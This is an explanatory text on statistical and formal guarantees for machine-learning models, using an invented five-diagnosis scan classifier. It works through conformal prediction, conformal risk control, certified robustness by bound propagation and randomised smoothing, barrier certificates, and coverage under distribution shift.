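The proof of coverage is short and assumes nothing about the quality of the model. Once the model is fixed, each score depends only on one scan and its correct diagnosis. If the new scan is exchangeable with the 999 calibration scans, its score is exchangeable with theirs. Without ties, it therefore has the same chance, 1 in 1,000, of taking each rank from lowest to highest. The set contains the correct diagnosis exactly when the new score is no higher than the 900th smallest calibration score, which happens when it ranks among the lowest 900 of the 1,000. The chance of this is 90%. For other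 values of n and α, the same argument gives

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Ties can raise coverage above the upper limit but cannot push it below the lower one.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new scan is ranked too. With only eight calibration scans, k would be 9. There is no ninth score, so the classifier would have to output all five diagnoses every time. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration cases, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

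The developers cannot reuse the training scans for calibration to avoid labeling more. Because of overfitting, a threshold based on those scans would probably be too low, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

### Coverage from a single calibration set

The 90% figure is an average over both new scans and the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. They have only one calibration set, and its threshold may be a little too high or too low. If the cases are i.i.d. and there are no ties, the coverage that a fixed calibration set gives on an unlimited supply of new scans follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

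With 999 calibration scans, coverage follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is just under one percentage point, so coverage usually lies between about 88% and 92%. With 99 scans, the range would be roughly 83% to 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes.

A hospital that wants more assurance about the coverage it gets from its own calibration set can use a stricter threshold. If the developers take roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th, they can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%. The calculation is the same binomial one used to bound an error rate on a test set. It requires i.i.d. cases, while the average guarantee requires only exchangeability.

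### What the choice of score changes

Every score gives the promised average coverage, but a poor score makes the sets large. If the scores were random numbers unrelated to the scans, each diagnosis would be in the set about 90% of the time, and the average set would contain about 4.5 of the five diagnoses, too many to be useful to a radiologist.

Scores based on the same model can also distribute errors differently. Angelopoulos and Bates note that one minus the probability gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups more often than necessary. Adaptive prediction sets instead add up the model's probabilities from the most likely diagnosis down to the one being scored. On the ambiguous scan above, the third diagnosis would score 0.48 + 0.31 + 0.16 = 0.95. This score is meant to even out coverage, but it usually produces larger sets.

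For a numerical prediction, such as a tumour's diameter, the simplest score is the distance between the predicted and true values. This score gives every patient an interval of the same width. Dividing the distance by the model's estimate of its uncertainty makes the interval wider for difficult scans and narrower for easy ones.

The coverage target also has to suit the model. The original two-answer classifier is right on 98% of scans. If the developers calibrated it to exactly 90% coverage with the simple probability score, at least 8% of scans would get an empty set, because 10% of sets would miss the correct answer and the classifier's errors could account for only 2%. At exactly 99% coverage, every scan would get at least one answer and at least 1% would get both.

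### Average coverage and coverage for a particular patient

Like an average error rate, average coverage can hide differences between groups. Suppose 80% of the scans are easy and 20% are hard, perhaps because an old illness has scarred the lungs. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the easy scans and 70% of the hard ones, average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. This meets the promised 90%, but a patient with a hard scan has a 30% chance of getting a set that omits the correct diagnosis.

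*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that a doctor's predictions could be right 95% of the time on average but always wrong for patients under 25. Patients would rather have conditional coverage, which means that predictions are right 95% of the time for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

No useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution when the inputs are continuous. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved versions of this result. As Barber and colleagues restate it, any method with such a guarantee must produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length.

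The proof relies on the fact that a finite sample cannot rule out a rare exception. For any scan x and any diagnosis y, however implausible, one can alter the population very slightly so that, with a tiny probability, the next case is exactly scan x with diagnosis y. The calibration data would almost certainly look the same as before, but the method must now include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. Since the method cannot distinguish the two populations, it must do the same in the original one. This holds for every x and y, so every diagnosis must appear in the set for every scan at least 90% of the time. A method that ignored the scans and listed all the diagnoses 90% of the time and none otherwise would do as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this applies to every continuous population, including smooth and simple ones, because the method must also work for difficult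 ones.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to raise average coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of its members. But 99.5% intervals are usually very wide, and the team proved that no method can do meaningfully better if it must protect every conceivable subgroup. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at each input, so the difficulty isn't limited to prediction sets.

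Developers can do much better if they define the groups in advance, calibrate each one separately, and use the threshold for the new patient's group. Suppose 799 of the calibration scans are easy and 200 are hard. The threshold for easy scans is the 720th smallest of their 799 scores, and the threshold for hard scans is the 181st smallest of their 200. Both groups then have at least 90% coverage on average. The hard scans get larger sets, and their coverage is less certain because their threshold is based on only 200 cases. It usually lies between about 86% and 94%.

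Groups can overlap, as when a patient is both elderly and scanned on the portable unit. For this case, Barber and colleagues propose calculating a slightly stricter threshold for each sufficiently large group and using the highest threshold that applies to the patient. This gives useful intervals as long as the collection of groups is not too complex for the amount of calibration data.

Developers can also calibrate a separate threshold for each diagnosis. This matters for rare diseases, because if 10% of patients are ill, sets with 95% average coverage could omit the correct disease for half of them. The correct diagnosis of a new scan is unknown, so the classifier compares each candidate diagnosis's score with the threshold for that diagnosis. For each disease, the sets then contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. A disease with fewer than nine calibration cases has no finite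 threshold at this level, so it would appear in every set.

These remedies protect only the groups that the developers thought to name. To find other weak spots, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend sorting labelled validation cases into bins by the size of their prediction sets and measuring coverage in each bin. Low coverage among scans whose prediction sets contain only one diagnosis, for example, would mean that the classifier is overconfident on some of them.

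When data drift, they are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. Some methods continually adjust the threshold in response, but *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) points out that correct long-run coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time.

### Capping other kinds of error

A prediction set either contains the correct answer or does not, but many errors are a matter of degree. A program that outlines tumours, for example, might find most of a tumour but miss its edge. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that caps the expected loss from such errors.

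Suppose the invented system also marks each pixel that it considers part of a tumour. A setting λ controls how cautious it is, and raising λ makes it mark more pixels. The loss for a scan is the share of its tumour pixels that the system leaves unmarked. The developers calculate the average loss R̂(λ) on n calibration scans and choose the smallest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α,

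where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. To cap the expected loss at 10% with 1,000 scans, they need an average calibration loss of at most 9.91%.

The term B/(n + 1) accounts for the new scan by assuming it has the worst possible loss. If the average loss over all n + 1 scans is at most 10% under that assumption, it is at most 10% whatever the new scan's real loss is. Under exchangeability, the new scan is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most 10%. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction.

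Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for checking. Over 1,000 random splits, the system missed an average of 9.87% of the polyp pixels per image, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, which the guarantee allows because it limits only the average. The guarantee would also allow a system to miss one polyp in ten completely and outline the other nine perfectly, which a doctor would probably consider much worse than missing a thin edge of each.

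The method requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The share of marked pixels that are healthy fails this condition because marking more pixels can raise or lower it. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a loss that violates the condition and for which their procedure comes arbitrarily close to the worst possible risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, both from 2026, continued work on this problem.

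*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proposed an earlier method that avoids this condition by treating the choice of setting as a series of hypothesis tests. The developers list the candidate settings in advance. For each one, they test the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the cap by calculating a p-value, an upper bound on the chance of seeing a calibration loss this low if the hypothesis were true. They keep the settings whose p-values are small enough to reject the hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. If the data are i.i.d., then with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting they keep has a true risk below the cap.

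For example, suppose the developers want at most 10% of the marked pixels on an average scan to be healthy, with 90% confidence, and test 20 settings on 1,000 scans. With the union bound, a setting passes if its p-value is at most 0.005, a twentieth of the 10% chance of error that 90% confidence allows. A setting with an average loss of 7% has a p-value of about 0.0015 and passes, while one with a loss of 7.5% has a p-value of about 0.01 and fails.

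The developers can often do better by deciding in advance to test the settings in order, starting with the one they expect to be safest. They test each at the full 10% level and stop at the first failure. The setting with a loss of 7.5% would now pass if all the settings before it passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues found this approach considerably more powerful than dividing the allowance equally.

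The guarantee holds simultaneously for all the settings that pass, so the developers can use the same calibration data to choose among them, for instance by taking the one that misses the fewest tumour pixels. They can also cap several risks together, such as missed tumour pixels and false marks. If no setting passes, the method returns none, and the developers need more data, a better model or a looser cap.

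### Using every labelled case

Split conformal prediction uses some labelled cases for training and others for calibration, which is wasteful when labels are scarce. Full conformal prediction uses all of them for both purposes. To decide whether pneumonia belongs in the set for a new scan, the developers add the scan to the data with the label "pneumonia", retrain the model on all n + 1 cases and compute every case's score. They keep pneumonia unless the new scan's score is among the highest 10%. They repeat this for the other diagnoses. When the candidate label is correct, the new case has been used in training in exactly the same way as the others, so the rank argument still applies.

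The drawback of full conformal prediction is that it requires retraining the model for every candidate label on every new scan. It also lacks split conformal prediction's guarantee about how much coverage varies between training sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, with a contrived score, full conformal prediction can have zero coverage for about 10% of training sets while still averaging 90% over all of them. They do not expect this with the scores used in practice, but the theory does not rule it out.

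*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) sharply reduces retraining time for image classifiers that use CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. The method first discards labels whose descriptions fit the image badly, which uses up half a percentage point of the permitted error. It then applies full conformal prediction to the remaining labels, with a simple classifier that it can update quickly instead of retraining from scratch. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, ordinary retraining would take an estimated 500 seconds per image. The faster classifier cut this to 0.33 seconds, and discarding labels cut it further to about 0.03 seconds.

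They compared the method with split conformal prediction on 11 datasets, using 16 labelled images per class on average and repeating each experiment 50 times. With a 90% coverage target, the new method's median set size was 1.9 labels, against 2.1 for the split method, but its mean was slightly larger, at 2.3 against 2.2. Its coverage was at least 89.5% in 81.8% of runs, compared with 77.1% for the split method. Most of this gain seems to come from the extra caution that the discarding step adds, because full conformal prediction without that step reached 89.5% in only 77.6% of runs.

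With four labelled images per class, the split method's coverage varied by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction. The full conformal method's coverage varied less, but its average fell slightly below the target. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not strictly apply to their fast classifier because it only approximates full retraining, though they found negligible differences from exact retraining in their tests.

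## Proving that no input in a region fails

Bounds on error rates and coverage allow rare failures, so they offer little protection when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker can usually make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by making changes too small for a person to see. These altered images, called adversarial examples, almost never appear in a random test set. Developers have trained networks to resist known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke many of these defences, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A proof that covers every input in a region also holds against any future attack that uses inputs from that region.

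The region is usually a small ball around one image, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. An ℓ2 ball limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to ε, so it allows a large change to one pixel or a tiny change to thousands. Either ball contains far too many images to test individually, so a verifier has to cover all of them at once.

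### Bound propagation by hand

Suppose a toy version of the invented classifier reads only two measurements from a scan, x₁ and x₂. It computes two hidden values,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and then a score, s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.35. A positive score means "disease". The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. A scan with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 0.45, so the answer is "disease". The developers want to prove that it stays "disease" if each measurement moves by up to 0.2.

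Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range. Here x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. Their sum, and therefore h₁, lies between 0.6 and 1.4. Their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.6. The lowest possible score appears to be 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.35 = −0.35, so the proof fails.

The true minimum is 0.05. The interval calculation gives a lower bound than this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same measurements. h₁ drops to 0.6 only if x₁ is 0.4, while h₂ reaches 0.6 only if x₁ is 0.8, and x₁ can't have both values in the same scan. In a deep network this kind of slack builds up from layer to layer.

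Linear bound propagation keeps the measurements in the formula. Since x₁ + x₂ is always positive here, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The input to h₂ can have either sign, so the graph of h₂ bends at zero, and the verifier covers the bend with a straight line that lies on or above it: h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Substituting both gives

s ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5,

which is at least −0.05. This is much closer to the truth but still not a proof. The remaining slack is the gap between the bend and the line.

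Splitting the problem at the bend closes this gap. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.25. The score is positive in both cases, so no scan in the region changes the answer. This method is called branch and bound. Fifty such bends could produce about 10¹⁵ cases, so verifiers use the linear bounds to settle whole groups of cases at once.

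Given enough time, a complete verifier will find either a proof or a counterexample. A conservative verifier may fail to prove a true statement, as the interval method did here.

### What complete verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, within the time limits. In 1,182 of these it found a counterexample, so a high score for the verifier is little evidence that the networks are safe. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

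Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks have only five inputs, and the properties cover ranges of flight conditions. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per problem and never finished some. Three tools now settle all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of a much larger network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel.

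Image classifiers are harder to verify when every pixel can change. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change to the pixels alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel could move by up to 2/255 (two brightness levels out of 255), the better network reached a certified accuracy of 66%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 84%, whereas an ordinary network can exceed 94%. At 8/255, the better network had a certified accuracy of 35% and an accuracy of 57% on unaltered images. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on up to 14% of images for one network.

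A verifier is also software and can contain errors. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a benchmark of small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a tool that wrongly called a network safe. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. This doesn't refute the 200 proofs, but it is a reason to want proofs that a separate program can check. The organisers hope eventually to require such proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers.

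### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. It builds a new classifier g from any existing classifier f by adding random noise to the image many times and taking the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Each pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f gives the top class with probability at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

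R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is the one-sided form, which assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival class.

The proof uses the worst case for f. Among all classifiers that give the top class with probability p_A around x, the one whose probability falls the most when the image shifts has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. A shift of length d lowers that probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), so any other classifier's probability is at least this high. This bound stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

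Suppose the invented classifier answers "disease" for at least 99% of noisy copies of a scan, where the noise has σ = 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the radius is about 1.16. A shift of 0.5 could lower the 99% to about 91% at worst, so "disease" would still be the majority answer.

The developers cannot compute p_A exactly, so they estimate it from noisy copies of the input. A small first sample identifies the likely top class, and a larger one gives a lower bound on p_A, using the same binomial calculation that bounds an error rate. About 9,930 votes for "disease" out of 10,000 would support a lower bound of 99% with 99.9% confidence. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Unlike a proof from bound propagation, a smoothing guarantee therefore has a confidence level, but the uncertainty comes from drawing the noise at random, not from sampling patients.

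The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. It is about 1.6 if all 10,000 votes agree and 1.9 if all 100,000 do. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 images with up to 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and reports certification nearly ten times faster.

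Certified accuracy on ImageNet has improved considerably since 2019. Many newer methods first remove the added noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to clean up noisy pictures. The cleaned images differ slightly from real ones. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the cleaning errors most likely to mislead it. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to represent clean and noisy versions of an image alike, so certification took much less computation than with a separate diffusion model.

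| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Images tested | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1.0 | ℓ2 radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The highest figures come from only 100 images, so the 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Like any test result, certified accuracy applies to future scans only under the usual sampling assumptions.

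### Barrier certificates for controlled systems

Each action a robot or drone takes changes its controller's next input, and a series of acceptable moves can still end in a crash. Proving that the controller handles one input correctly is therefore not enough, so a barrier certificate addresses the whole sequence of moves.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, describe a version for systems subject to chance. The state at step k + 1 is x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, ω_k), where u_k is the controller's action and ω_k a random disturbance. The certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

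- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than B(x).

The system then stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. This holds because a non-negative quantity that doesn't rise on average reaches 1 with probability at most its starting value.

For example, suppose a cart is x steps from the edge of a platform. Each time it moves, the controller sends it one step away from the edge, but with probability 1/3 the wheels slip and it ends up one step closer. Let B(x) = (1/2)ˣ, which equals 1 at the edge. Moving away halves B and slipping doubles it, so the expected next value of B is (2/3)(1/2)B(x) + (1/3)(2)B(x) = B(x), and the third condition holds. A cart that starts seven steps from the edge therefore has at most a 1 in 128 chance of ever going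 over.

The calculation depends on the probability of slipping. If rain raises it to 40%, the expected value of B rises by 10% at each step, so the certificate is no longer valid. The true chance of going over the edge becomes (2/3)⁷, or about 5.9%.

For complicated systems, engineers often train a neural network as B. They must then check the third condition at every state, which they can sometimes do with the same verifiers that check image classifiers. If the dynamics are unknown, they cannot prove the condition this way, so Cao and colleagues test it against observed behaviour while the system runs.

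### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to extend this approach to AI systems in general. It calls for three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model". In the cart example, the slipping rule is the world model, staying on the platform is the specification, and the algebra serves as the verifier.

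The main objection is that a valid proof doesn't guarantee safety if the world model is wrong or the specification is incomplete. The rain made the cart about seven times as dangerous as certified, even though the algebra was correct. The specification also omits people standing on the platform, so a cart could run them over and still satisfy it. For an AI system that advises patients or writes software, the model and the specification would both have to cover human behaviour, which is far harder to model than a cart's wheels. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Yu (2026) concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions.

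The proposal already addresses part of this objection. Its world model only has to include every effect relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. The proposal also allows a set of world models instead of a single one. The cart's engineers could follow this advice by allowing for any slipping probability up to 40%. The function B(x) = (2/3)ˣ satisfies the third condition for all these probabilities, but the cart would have to start 12 steps from the edge, instead of seven, to keep the risk below 0.8%.

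This reply is convincing when engineers know which quantities are uncertain and can put limits on them. It is much weaker when the model omits an effect entirely. For example, widening the range of slipping probabilities does not account for a platform that collapses, and a model that allowed for every possible effect would rule out any useful action.

The examples researchers have built so far are small. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition combines a controller, its dynamics and a learned safety certificate into a single network. The task is to determine whether the certificate holds throughout a bounded state space of two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six certificates valid and six invalid. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a simplified drone, and the two leading tools settled all 80 of its problems. This benchmark replaces the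 drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply to the approximation and do not establish how closely a real drone follows it.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that more general agents should learn world models that software can formally analyse, and should measure and correct those models' errors as they go. It cites early results on parts of this plan, including world models with measurable error, but the complete system is still only a proposal.

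### Fog, new scanners and new diseases

The balls that verifiers can certify are tiny compared with the changes to inputs that occur in deployment, such as fog in a photograph. Suppose the invented classifier reads greyscale scans of 224 by 224 pixels. A new scanner that brightened every pixel by 1.3 levels out of 255 would shift each scan by the full certified radius of 1.16.

Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the same uniform grey image, so a classifier certified at that radius on every image would have to give them all the same answer. A ball contains every change up to a given size, whereas fog and new scanners alter images in particular ways.

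Some researchers therefore define the region by the cause of the change. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the cause is a movement of the camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A benchmark on handwritten digits uses a generative model to produce slanted versions of each digit, and six tools settled all 72 problems. The proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. A similar proof for fog would need a generator whose output included all the fog a car might encounter, and no verifier can establish this coverage from the network alone.

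A new disease is harder still, because the developers have no examples to build a generator from. Smoothing can even certify a wrong answer in this case. If the invented classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a scan showing the new disease as "healthy", the certified radius is the same 1.16.

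## Checking whether a guarantee survives a changed population

A guarantee can fail even when every new input resembles something in the test data. In the five-diagnosis example, average coverage was 90%, with 95% on easy scans and 70% on hard ones. Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for patients with old lung disease, and hard scans rise from 20% to 60% of cases. Average coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, so the sets omit the correct diagnosis in 20% of cases instead of the guaranteed 10%. A detector for novel inputs would not help, because the calibration set already contained plenty of hard scans.

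Separate thresholds for easy and hard scans would have prevented this, but developers can set them only for groups they have identified in advance. Otherwise, they can recalibrate on labelled scans from the new population, or adapt the old guarantee by making an assumption about how the two populations are related. Adapting takes less work, but the new guarantee depends on that assumption being right.

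### Reweighting the old cases

Importance weighting makes the old calibration cases stand in for the new population by counting some of them more heavily than others. The weight of a case x is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Easy scans get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and hard scans a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. In a calibration set of 1,000 scans, the 800 easy ones count as 400 and the 200 hard ones as 600, matching the clinic's mix. The old prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis for 760 of the easy scans and 140 of the hard ones, so weighted coverage is (0.5 × 760 + 3 × 140)/1,000 = 80%. The developers can therefore detect the fall in coverage without labelling any scans from the clinic.

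Restoring 90% coverage at the clinic requires raising the threshold until the calibration scores at or below it carry 90% of the total weight, which includes the new scan's weight. The new threshold might cover 97.5% of easy scans and 85% of hard ones, which averages 90% over the clinic's mix of scans. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this version of conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are known exactly.

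Heavy weights make the calibration set less informative, because a few cases dominate the result. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 1,000²/(800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500, so the weighted set is roughly as informative as 500 unweighted cases. If hard scans had made up only 2% of the old population, their weight would be 30 and the effective sample size about 55. If the old population had contained no hard scans, reweighting could not correct for the change.

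The method also assumes that the same scan would still have the same correct diagnosis, and that the clinic's hard scans resemble the old hard ones. With real images, developers have to estimate the weights, often by training a second classifier to tell old scans from new ones. If that classifier gives a scan a probability p of being new, and the two samples are equally large, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). Errors in these estimates affect coverage. A change of scanner can make old and new scans so easy to tell apart that almost every old scan gets a weight near zero.

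### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Under label shift, thresholds calibrated separately for each diagnosis keep their coverage, because scans for each diagnosis, such as pneumonia, still look the same and produce the same range of scores. Developers need to correct a single threshold or an overall error rate for the new prevalence, which they can estimate without labels.

The original two-answer classifier flags 90% of scans with disease and 1.1% of healthy ones. If a fraction π of patients are ill, it should flag 0.9π + 0.011(1 − π) of all scans. At a clinic where it flags 27.8%, solving for π gives a prevalence of 30%, which implies the 3.8% error rate calculated earlier. With several diagnoses, the same reasoning gives a system of equations, and the estimates become unstable if the classifier often confuses one disease with another.

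A different change could produce the same 27.8%. Suppose the share of patients who are ill stays at 10%, but a new scanner makes the classifier flag 21% of healthy people. The true error rate would be about 20%, while the label-shift correction would still give 3.8%. The correction is safe only if the developers have good reason to think prevalence alone has changed.

### Worst-case and discrepancy bounds

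Robust methods assume only that the new population lies within some distance of the old one, and their guarantee holds for even the worst population within that distance. The strength of the guarantee depends on how distance is measured. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, so coverage cannot fall by more than this distance. In the lung clinic, 40% of cases have moved from easy to hard, so the distance is 0.4. The bound therefore guarantees coverage of only 50%, although actual coverage is 80%. To guarantee 90%, the sets would have to list all five diagnoses.

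A limit on the weights works better in this example. If no kind of case becomes more than three times as common, the miss rate can at most triple, to 30%. The developers can therefore guarantee 90% coverage at the clinic by calibrating for 96.7% coverage on the old population.

A third option is to limit how far each image can shift. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) considers changes in sensing conditions that leave the frequency of each class the same and shift each image by at most a distance ρ. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, each score moves by at most Lρ, and coverage changes by at most CLρ, where C is the highest density of the calibration scores. For example, if scores move by up to 0.02 and their density never exceeds 4, coverage falls by at most eight percentage points.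 Engineers have to supply ρ from what they know about the sensor.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed a bound on the error rate that replaces part of this outside knowledge with a measurement. For a two-answer classifier f from a family H, it has the form

R_new(f) ≤ R_old(f) + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees in the old population and how often it disagrees in the new one. Developers can estimate D from unlabelled scans, although searching over all pairs may be difficult. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new errors that any single classifier in H could achieve. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new population, which the developers don't have.

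If the invented classifier has an old error rate of 2%, D is 5% and λ is 3%, its new error rate is at most 10%. If a second hospital has identical scans but a grading scale that gives 30% of them a different label, D is zero. However, no classifier can agree with both hospitals on those scans, so λ is at least 30%. Developers who leave out λ or assume it is small no longer have a guarantee.

### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

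Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It uses each correct answer, once it arrives, to adjust the threshold for the next case:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(m_t − α),

where m_t is 1 if the set for case t missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss raises the threshold by 0.009 and a success lowers it by 0.001. The threshold therefore settles only when there is one miss for every nine successes.

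Adding up the updates over T cases gives q_{T+1} − q₁ = η(number of misses − αT). If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot move far outside that range, because it falls when it is above 1 (no case is a miss) and rises when it is below 0 (every case is a miss). The overall miss rate must then be within about 1/(ηT) of 10%. Whatever the sequence of cases, the difference is at most about one percentage point after 10,000 cases, but it could still be ten points after 1,000.

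This guarantee applies to the long-run average. Coverage of 80% for half the year and 100% for the other half would meet a 90% target. So would a method that ignored the scans and listed every diagnosis for nine patients in ten and none for the tenth. Liang and colleagues propose judging methods by how far coverage departs from the target at each step, so that high coverage in one month cannot offset low coverage in another. Their algorithm rebuilds the calibration set when it detects drift. Its total departure from the target is close to the smallest that any method could achieve, but the proof requires cases to be independent.

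Both approaches need the correct answer soon after each prediction. A retailer forecasting tomorrow's sales learns the actual figure the next day, but a hospital that waits months for biopsy results would be adjusting its threshold based on patients from that long ago.

### What unlabelled cases cannot settle

New scans are usually plentiful even when diagnoses are scarce. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that no number of unlabelled scans can replace the missing diagnoses unless some assumption links the old population to the new one. Their result concerns coverage for each class separately, using prediction sets small enough to be useful. Without the size requirement, listing every diagnosis for every patient would achieve this coverage with no labels.

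The proof compares two populations that differ only in their labels. Suppose 10% of the scans at a new clinic are hazy, and the model gives pneumonia a very low probability on all of them. In population 1, 10% of all scans show pneumonia, and none of these are hazy. In population 2, the same clear scans show pneumonia, and so does every hazy scan. The unlabelled scans and the old labelled data are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these data must treat both populations alike.

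In population 2, half of the pneumonia cases are hazy. Even if the sets include pneumonia for every clear case, they must also include it for 80% of the hazy scans to reach 90% coverage. Those additions are all unnecessary in population 1. Any of the other diagnoses could just as well cause the haze. The more common a diagnosis is among the clear scans, the less often a method has to list it for hazy ones, but a method that allows for every possibility must still list at least 3.6 of the five diagnoses, on average, for each hazy scan. Collecting more unlabelled scans would make the estimated share of hazy scans more precise but would not reveal what causes the haze.

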